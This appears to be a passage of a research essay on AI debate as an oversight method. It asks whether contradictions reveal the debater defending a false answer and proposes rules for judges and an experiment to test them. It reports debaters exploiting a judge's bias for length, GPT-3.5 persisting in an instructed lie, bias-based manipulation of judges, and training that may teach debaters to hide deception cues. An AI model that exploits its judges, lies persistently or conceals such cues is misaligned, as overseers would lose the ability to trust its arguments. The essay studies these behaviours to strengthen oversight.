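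Kim and colleagues tested how stable the personas' answers were by repeating the basic questions in a new session, without any record of the first. Average agreement ranged from 31% to 92% across the eight groups. For seven groups, they then shuffled the questions and made the model always choose the most probable next word. Agreement rose slightly in five groups and fell in two. Removing randomness from the word choice therefore did not make the personas reliably consistent, and Kim and colleagues conclude that question order alone can change the answers.

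The wording of a question can have a similar effect, because the model calculates its probabilities from text that includes the question. A debater might agree that a study "supports" a claim but deny that it "is evidence for" the claim, even though the judge means the same thing by both. PICon repeats its basic questions in the same words, so its results do not show how often rewording a question changes the answer.

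Models can also lose track of what they have said, because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once (the context window) and may overlook an early statement in a long conversation. In most cases, the personas' internal and retest consistency fell slightly as the interview grew longer, and Kim and colleagues think the growing record probably caused this. In cross-examination, the copy lacks the later context by design, so it will disagree with an honest debater that has corrected a mistake since the copy was made.

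Another cause is the position researchers assign to a debater. A model may have to defend an answer it would reject if asked directly. Its arguments then support one answer while its other statements support the other, as when GPT-4 gave away the correct answer in a summary. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found a related effect on subjective questions, where models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their beliefs. But a model's beliefs can be wrong, so the assignment may make it contradict itself while it is defending the correct answer.

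Finally, a false claim may be impossible to reconcile with everything else the debater says. The debater that counted five primes could defend each part of its argument, but not all of them together. A model can also contradict itself by inventing details. When Kim and colleagues confined an interview to one topic, such as the persona's job, the Character.ai and Human Simulacra personas kept answering but contradicted themselves more. Kim and colleagues infer that these personas invented details that were not in their profiles, then contradicted them when later questions returned to the same point. This test used only one persona from each group, so it is weak evidence about how often invention causes contradictions. A debater with the correct answer runs the same risk if it invents a detail to fill a gap in its argument.

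## What the findings imply for judges of AI debates

The research on interviews applies to AI debate only by analogy. Human liars contradict the evidence much more often than truth tellers do, especially when they have to answer before seeing it. If a debater defending a false answer is in a similar position, a judge should look for the same contradictions. But AI debaters differ from suspects in ways that could make contradictions a stronger or weaker sign of lying, and the debate experiments described so far did not measure how strong a sign they are.

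### Matching interviews to debates

Suppose two debaters have read a story that the judge has not, and are debating why a ship's captain turned back. One debater says, correctly, that she had received a message from home. The other says she had learned of a fuel leak. All four kinds of inconsistency could appear in the second debater's case.

| In an interview | In a debate | Example |
|---|---|---|
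| Within-statement | A conflict within one speech | The captain knew about the leak when she gave the order, and the leak surprised her an hour later. |
| Between-statement | A conflict between one debater's speeches in different rounds | The engineer found the leak in round one, but the captain found it in round three. |
| Within-group | A conflict between copies of one model | One copy puts the captain's order at breakfast, and another puts it at midnight. |
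| Statement-evidence | A conflict with a source the judge can check | The debater says the crew knew about the leak before the order, but a verified quotation shows that they found it afterwards. |

Copies of a model answer separately, as two suspects do, but they have had the same training, so they may well invent the same detail. Agreement between copies is therefore weaker evidence of truth than agreement between people.

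A quotation and a door log are more alike. Software can guarantee that the quoted words appear in the story, but the judge still has to decide what they mean, as the detective had to decide what the log showed about Martin.

### Where the analogy fails

A debater usually has no personal event to remember. An honest debater with the story in front of it has less reason than an honest witness to change its account, so any contradiction of the story should be stronger evidence of lying. But the debater with the false answer has also read the story and, unlike a guilty suspect who has to guess what the interviewer has found, knows every passage its opponent could quote. It will therefore contradict the story less often, so inconsistency is likely to be a weaker cue overall when both debaters have the whole source.

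The debater may also believe the false answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* objects that debate researchers treat defending an incorrect answer as lying, although a liar must believe the claim is false. *Did you lie?* (2026) adds that a model's beliefs can be hard to infer, since different beliefs may lead to the same behaviour. A judge who only has to choose the correct answer doesn't need to know whether the other debater lied, but sincere mistakes also make inconsistency a weaker cue, because a debater that has misread the story has nothing to hide and may give the same wrong account every time.

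Nobody knows whether AI debaters have anything that corresponds to mental load in people. A very long transcript or a tight limit on a model's private reasoning might make it harder for the model to keep track of a false story, but either might harm an honest debater just as much. This uncertainty matters little to judges, because adding mental load did not reliably make even human liars less consistent.

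Being able to question copies should make the cue stronger. A detective can interview Martin for the first time only once, but a judge can question any number of new copies of a debater, none of which remembers the debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that, in an idealised model, ordinary debate can settle problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are too long for anyone to read out.

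For example, a debater might claim to have an enormous table that proves its case. Nobody can read the whole table, but an opponent can ask separate copies of the debater for individual entries and check whether they fit together. If the table doesn't exist, copies that haven't been told why they are being asked will have difficulty producing entries that match. But real models' answers also vary by chance, so conflicting entries are informative only if the judge knows how often an honest debater's copies would disagree.

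Training could weaken the cue. A suspect may face a few interviews in a lifetime, but a model can go through thousands of debates in training that rewards whatever persuades the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to write much longer arguments and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. With limits of up to 150 words, the judge remained reliable for much longer than when it assessed solutions without a critic. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. A judge impressed by consistency would give them another weakness to exploit.

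### Comparing two debaters

A debate judge has an advantage over a detective, who has to decide whether a single suspect is lying. In the usual experiment, the judge hears two debaters and knows that exactly one of them is defending the false answer, so the judge can compare their consistency without deciding how much inconsistency indicates lying.

Suppose that each debater's inconsistency score comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for debaters with the true answer and *g* for debaters with the false one. If the two scores are independent, the difference between them has an average of *g* and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. A judge who rejects the less consistent debater's answer is right whenever this difference is positive, so

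accuracy = Φ(*g*/√2)

The pooled effect sizes for people give the following results:

| Kind of inconsistency | *g* | Judging one speaker | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-statement | 0.05 | 51% | 51% |
| Within-statement | 0.22 | 54% | 56% |
| Statement-evidence | 1.38 | 75% | 84% |

Effect sizes may be quite different for AI debaters, so these percentages illustrate the reasoning rather than estimate how well anyone would judge them. They do show that comparing two speakers helps a lot when the cue is strong and hardly at all when it is weak.

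A comparison also cancels out whatever affects both debaters equally. For instance, a confusing story might make both of them less consistent, so that their scores are correlated. If the correlation is *r*, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is √(2(1 − *r*)). With an effect size of 0.22, a correlation of .5 raises accuracy from 56% to 59%.

Unequal questioning can make judges less accurate, because a debater who answers more questions has more chances to contradict itself. Suppose the judge asks the honest debater more questions, and this raises its inconsistency score by 0.3 standard deviations. With an effect size of 0.22, accuracy falls to Φ((0.22 − 0.3)/√2), or 48%, which is worse than chance. Judges should therefore ask both debaters the same number of questions and, where possible, the same ones.

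If contradictions are rare, comparing the two debaters adds very little. Suppose that 5% of debaters with the false answer contradict themselves, and 1% of those with the true answer do. In about 94% of debates, both debaters or neither will do so, and the judge has to guess. In the other 6%, the debater that contradicts itself has the false answer 84% of the time. The judge's overall accuracy is 52%, the same as for a single speaker.

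The calculation is also valid only if one of the two answers is right. Michael and colleagues found that the question or its official answer was faulty in 13% of the debates their judges got wrong. When neither answer fits the story, the difference in consistency may show only which debater argues better.

### Ask before showing the source

Results from studies of the Strategic Use of Evidence technique suggest that debaters should commit themselves on a point before anyone quotes the passage about it. For example, the debater with the correct answer might first ask whether the crew knew about the leak when the captain gave the order. If its opponent says yes, it can then quote the passage in which the engineer finds the leak that evening. If it quotes the passage first, the opponent can say that the captain had suspected a leak all along.

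Researchers have already borrowed interview techniques to question language models. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) discusses the strategic use of evidence, among other methods, but its aim is to find out whether a model encountered a particular person or thing in its training data, so the paper is not evidence that the technique exposes false arguments.

When both debaters have read the story, withholding a quotation hides only which passage the opponent will use. Even that may not matter if a debater can check every answer against the whole story. A capable debater would then contradict the story only when defending its false answer required it, and the judge would have used a round of debate for little benefit. Questioning a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later rounds makes it harder for the copy to guess which answer will matter, but the copy can still check the text.

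The rule should help most when the evidence is new to the debater. In a debate about whether a computer program works, for example, the judge could ask both sides what it will do with a particular input, and then run the program. Neither debater can look up the result, and a wrong prediction counts against a sincere debater as well as a lying one.

### Give most weight to conflicts with a source

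A conflict between a claim and a verified quotation deserves more weight as a sign of lying than a change of wording or an added detail. Effect sizes from studies of people support this, and a language model may reword an answer by chance.

Some evidence from debates suggests that checking sources helps. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate between two AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. Of the 242 who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on factors such as motive. But careful readers may be more likely both to notice physical evidence and to reach the right verdict. The debates also covered only four stories, so physical evidence may just have been a good guide in those cases.

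In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied AI judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judge checked the solution for itself in almost all of its correct verdicts with a critic. In the other two, judges often just summarised what the critic had said. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, checked for itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

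The critics in the two unsuccessful pairings were also no better than the judges at recognising correct solutions, so more checking might not have been enough. Elasky and colleagues could not separate the two explanations with only five pairings. Their results still suggest that a judge should check a critic's claim that an opponent has contradicted the text, because the contradiction may not exist.

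A debater can also mislead a judge without contradicting anything. Liu and colleagues told their debaters to stick to the facts of the story, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias. Some versions repeated an early piece of information to anchor the reader's judgment, and others used faulty logic, jargon or extra length. These changes shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical manipulation may have a smaller effect. A judge who looked only for conflicts with the story could have missed all of these changes. When there are no conflicts, the judge has to assess how well the quoted passages support each answer.

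### Ask for an explanation before deciding

An honest debater may contradict itself because it misread the story or used a word in two senses, so a judge who finds a contradiction should ask the debater to explain it and let the opponent respond. Judges often decide too quickly. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges had stopped after one round, or immediately after changing their minds, in 33% of the debates they got wrong. The researchers suggest making judges wait at least one more round in either case.

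A dishonest debater can offer an explanation too. In an experiment described in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to lie and checked that it repeated the lie when questioned. They then tried changing the subject, telling it that it could stop lying, and discussing lying with it, but it never admitted that it had lied. The paper warns that inconsistency is not always strong evidence of lying, because models can often explain it plausibly. Newer models are probably better than GPT-3.5 at giving such explanations.

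A judge should therefore give little weight to a plausible explanation and more weight to the lack of one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of debaters with the true answer and 70% of those with the false answer can explain a contradiction plausibly. If the contradiction alone has a diagnostic value of 5 as a sign of the false answer, a plausible explanation lowers that value only to 5 × 70/90, or 3.9, while failure to explain raises it to 5 × 30/10, or 15. If the judge began with even odds, the probability that this debater has the false answer is 83% after the contradiction alone, 80% if the debater explains it plausibly, and 94% if not.

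An explanation is more useful if it makes a new claim that the judge can check. If the debater says it confused two leaks, the judge can ask for a quotation that mentions the other one. Extra rounds of argument alone may not help much, at least with AI judges. In the three pairings where Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the full debate or only the opening arguments.

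### Do not reward consistency for its own sake

A judge should penalise an unresolved contradiction on a point that matters, but should not credit a debater just for never changing its story. The debate rules in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) go further, stating that shifting or contradicting one's own arguments damages credibility. Under such a rule, an honest debater that notices its own mistake has a reason to defend it. A better rule would let the debater withdraw the claim and lose only that claim and whatever depended on it.

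Rewarding consistency is even riskier in training. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) took 108 models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave and tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example across different wordings of the same question. The training usually reduced reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. But each method made models more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with a user's mistakes) more often than not, and reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

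Africa and Mani also prove a result about methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Such a method increases bad behaviour if high-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and reduces it if they are less likely to be. Suppose that half of a debater's draft speeches sound consistent, and that 40% of those are misleading, compared with 20% of the others. A randomly chosen draft is misleading 30% of the time. If training generates three drafts and keeps one that sounds consistent whenever there is one, the kept draft is misleading 37.5% of the time. If the 40% and 20% were swapped, it would be misleading 22.5% of the time. In their experiments, however, this kind of selection explained only part of the reduction in reward hacking. Much of it came simply from training models on their own outputs.

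Some kinds of consistency are worth training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes training a model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain request. The target answers come from the same model when prompted to be honest. If this works, a debater's steadiness under questioning would be a good sign of honesty. But a judge who sees only the debate cannot tell whether training made the debater stick to honest answers or to its side of the argument.

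Too much leniency also hurts honest debaters, because pointing out contradictions is one of the main ways they can expose a false argument. Michael and colleagues expect penalties for exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve, since strong debaters with the true answer should make fewer mistakes. That is a good reason to penalise contradictions about central claims more heavily over time, but not to reward a debater for having none.

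### Tell judges in advance which conflicts matter

Informed observers did far better than naive ones in Mac Giolla and Luke's meta-analysis, so debate judges may also need to know what to look for. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, only 30% of people correctly identified which side's arguments were biased. These people chose the biased side 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. Liu and colleagues proposed checklists for judges but did not test any.

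The checklist should focus on claims that the answer depends on. Judges should look first for a conflict between such a claim and a verified quotation, then for two statements about the claim that cannot both be true. They should ignore new wording, added details and omissions unless these change the argument. The distinction between central and minor claims is based more on common sense than on data, and *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* recommends that future research on interviews examine it.

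Instructions to AI judges need testing too. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 14.0 percentage points under one prompt and 7.3 under a simpler one. Most of that difference arose because the judge scored higher without a critic under the simpler prompt. A comparison based on a single prompt could therefore be misleading about how much debate helps.

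If judges look for certain conflicts, training will favour debaters that avoid them. Keeping the checklist secret will not help for long, because debaters can learn from the verdicts which arguments win. This is a strong reason to keep changing and testing the list. Checking for contradictions with the source is safer than checking whether a debater sounds consistent, because a debater can sound consistent while defending a false claim. To avoid contradicting the source, it has to give up every claim that the source refutes or become vague, and a judge can count a refusal to answer a clear question against it.

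### An experiment to test the rules

Michael and colleagues' debate format would suit a test of these rules, because the judge has not read the story and the software marks genuine quotations. One copy of a current model would defend the true answer and another the false one, and the judge would question both over three rounds, as in Rahman and colleagues' debates. Each person would judge only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier debates what a false answer looks like.

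In the experiment, half of the judges would receive the checklist, and the other half would receive equally long advice about reading carefully. The software would release the key passage at the start of half of the debates, and in the rest only after both debaters had answered the same questions about it. The side with the true answer would speak first in half of the debates, because Liu and colleagues' judges were right 63% of the time when that side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

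Researchers would also need to measure how much each debater's answers vary by chance. They could put every question to 20 new copies of each debater, because testing only the debater with the false answer would make ordinary variation look like a sign of falsehood. If each copy of an honest debater has a 5% chance of giving a stray answer, one stray answer among the 20 would be unremarkable, but there is only a 1.6% chance of four or more.

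Coders who do not know the correct answers would then count all four kinds of inconsistency. The counts would show whether debaters with false answers contradict the story more often, and whether releasing the passage late widens the gap. The judges' verdicts would show whether the judges use this difference. They would be easier to interpret than verdicts in most lie detection experiments, because a judge who becomes more suspicious of everyone still has to choose one debater, so higher accuracy would mean the judge had become better at telling the two apart.

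If the checklist raised accuracy from 60% to 70%, researchers would need about 350 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Testing whether the checklist helps 10 percentage points more when the passage comes late would take about 2,900 judges in total. The judges should also see many different debates, since even a large number of verdicts on a few stories would be weak evidence about other stories.

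AI judges would be cheaper, but they can't replace people in this experiment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but did not reliably help AI judges. But in Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges were right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as people, and 78.5% of the time when they imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. Researchers should therefore test both human and AI judges and report the results separately.

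In a second stage, researchers would train the debaters against judges who use the checklist, then repeat the experiment with new stories. If contradictions became rarer and the judges less accurate, the debaters would have learned to hide the signs the judges relied on. If the judges remained accurate, the checklist would have passed a much harder test than any researchers have set for human interviewers.
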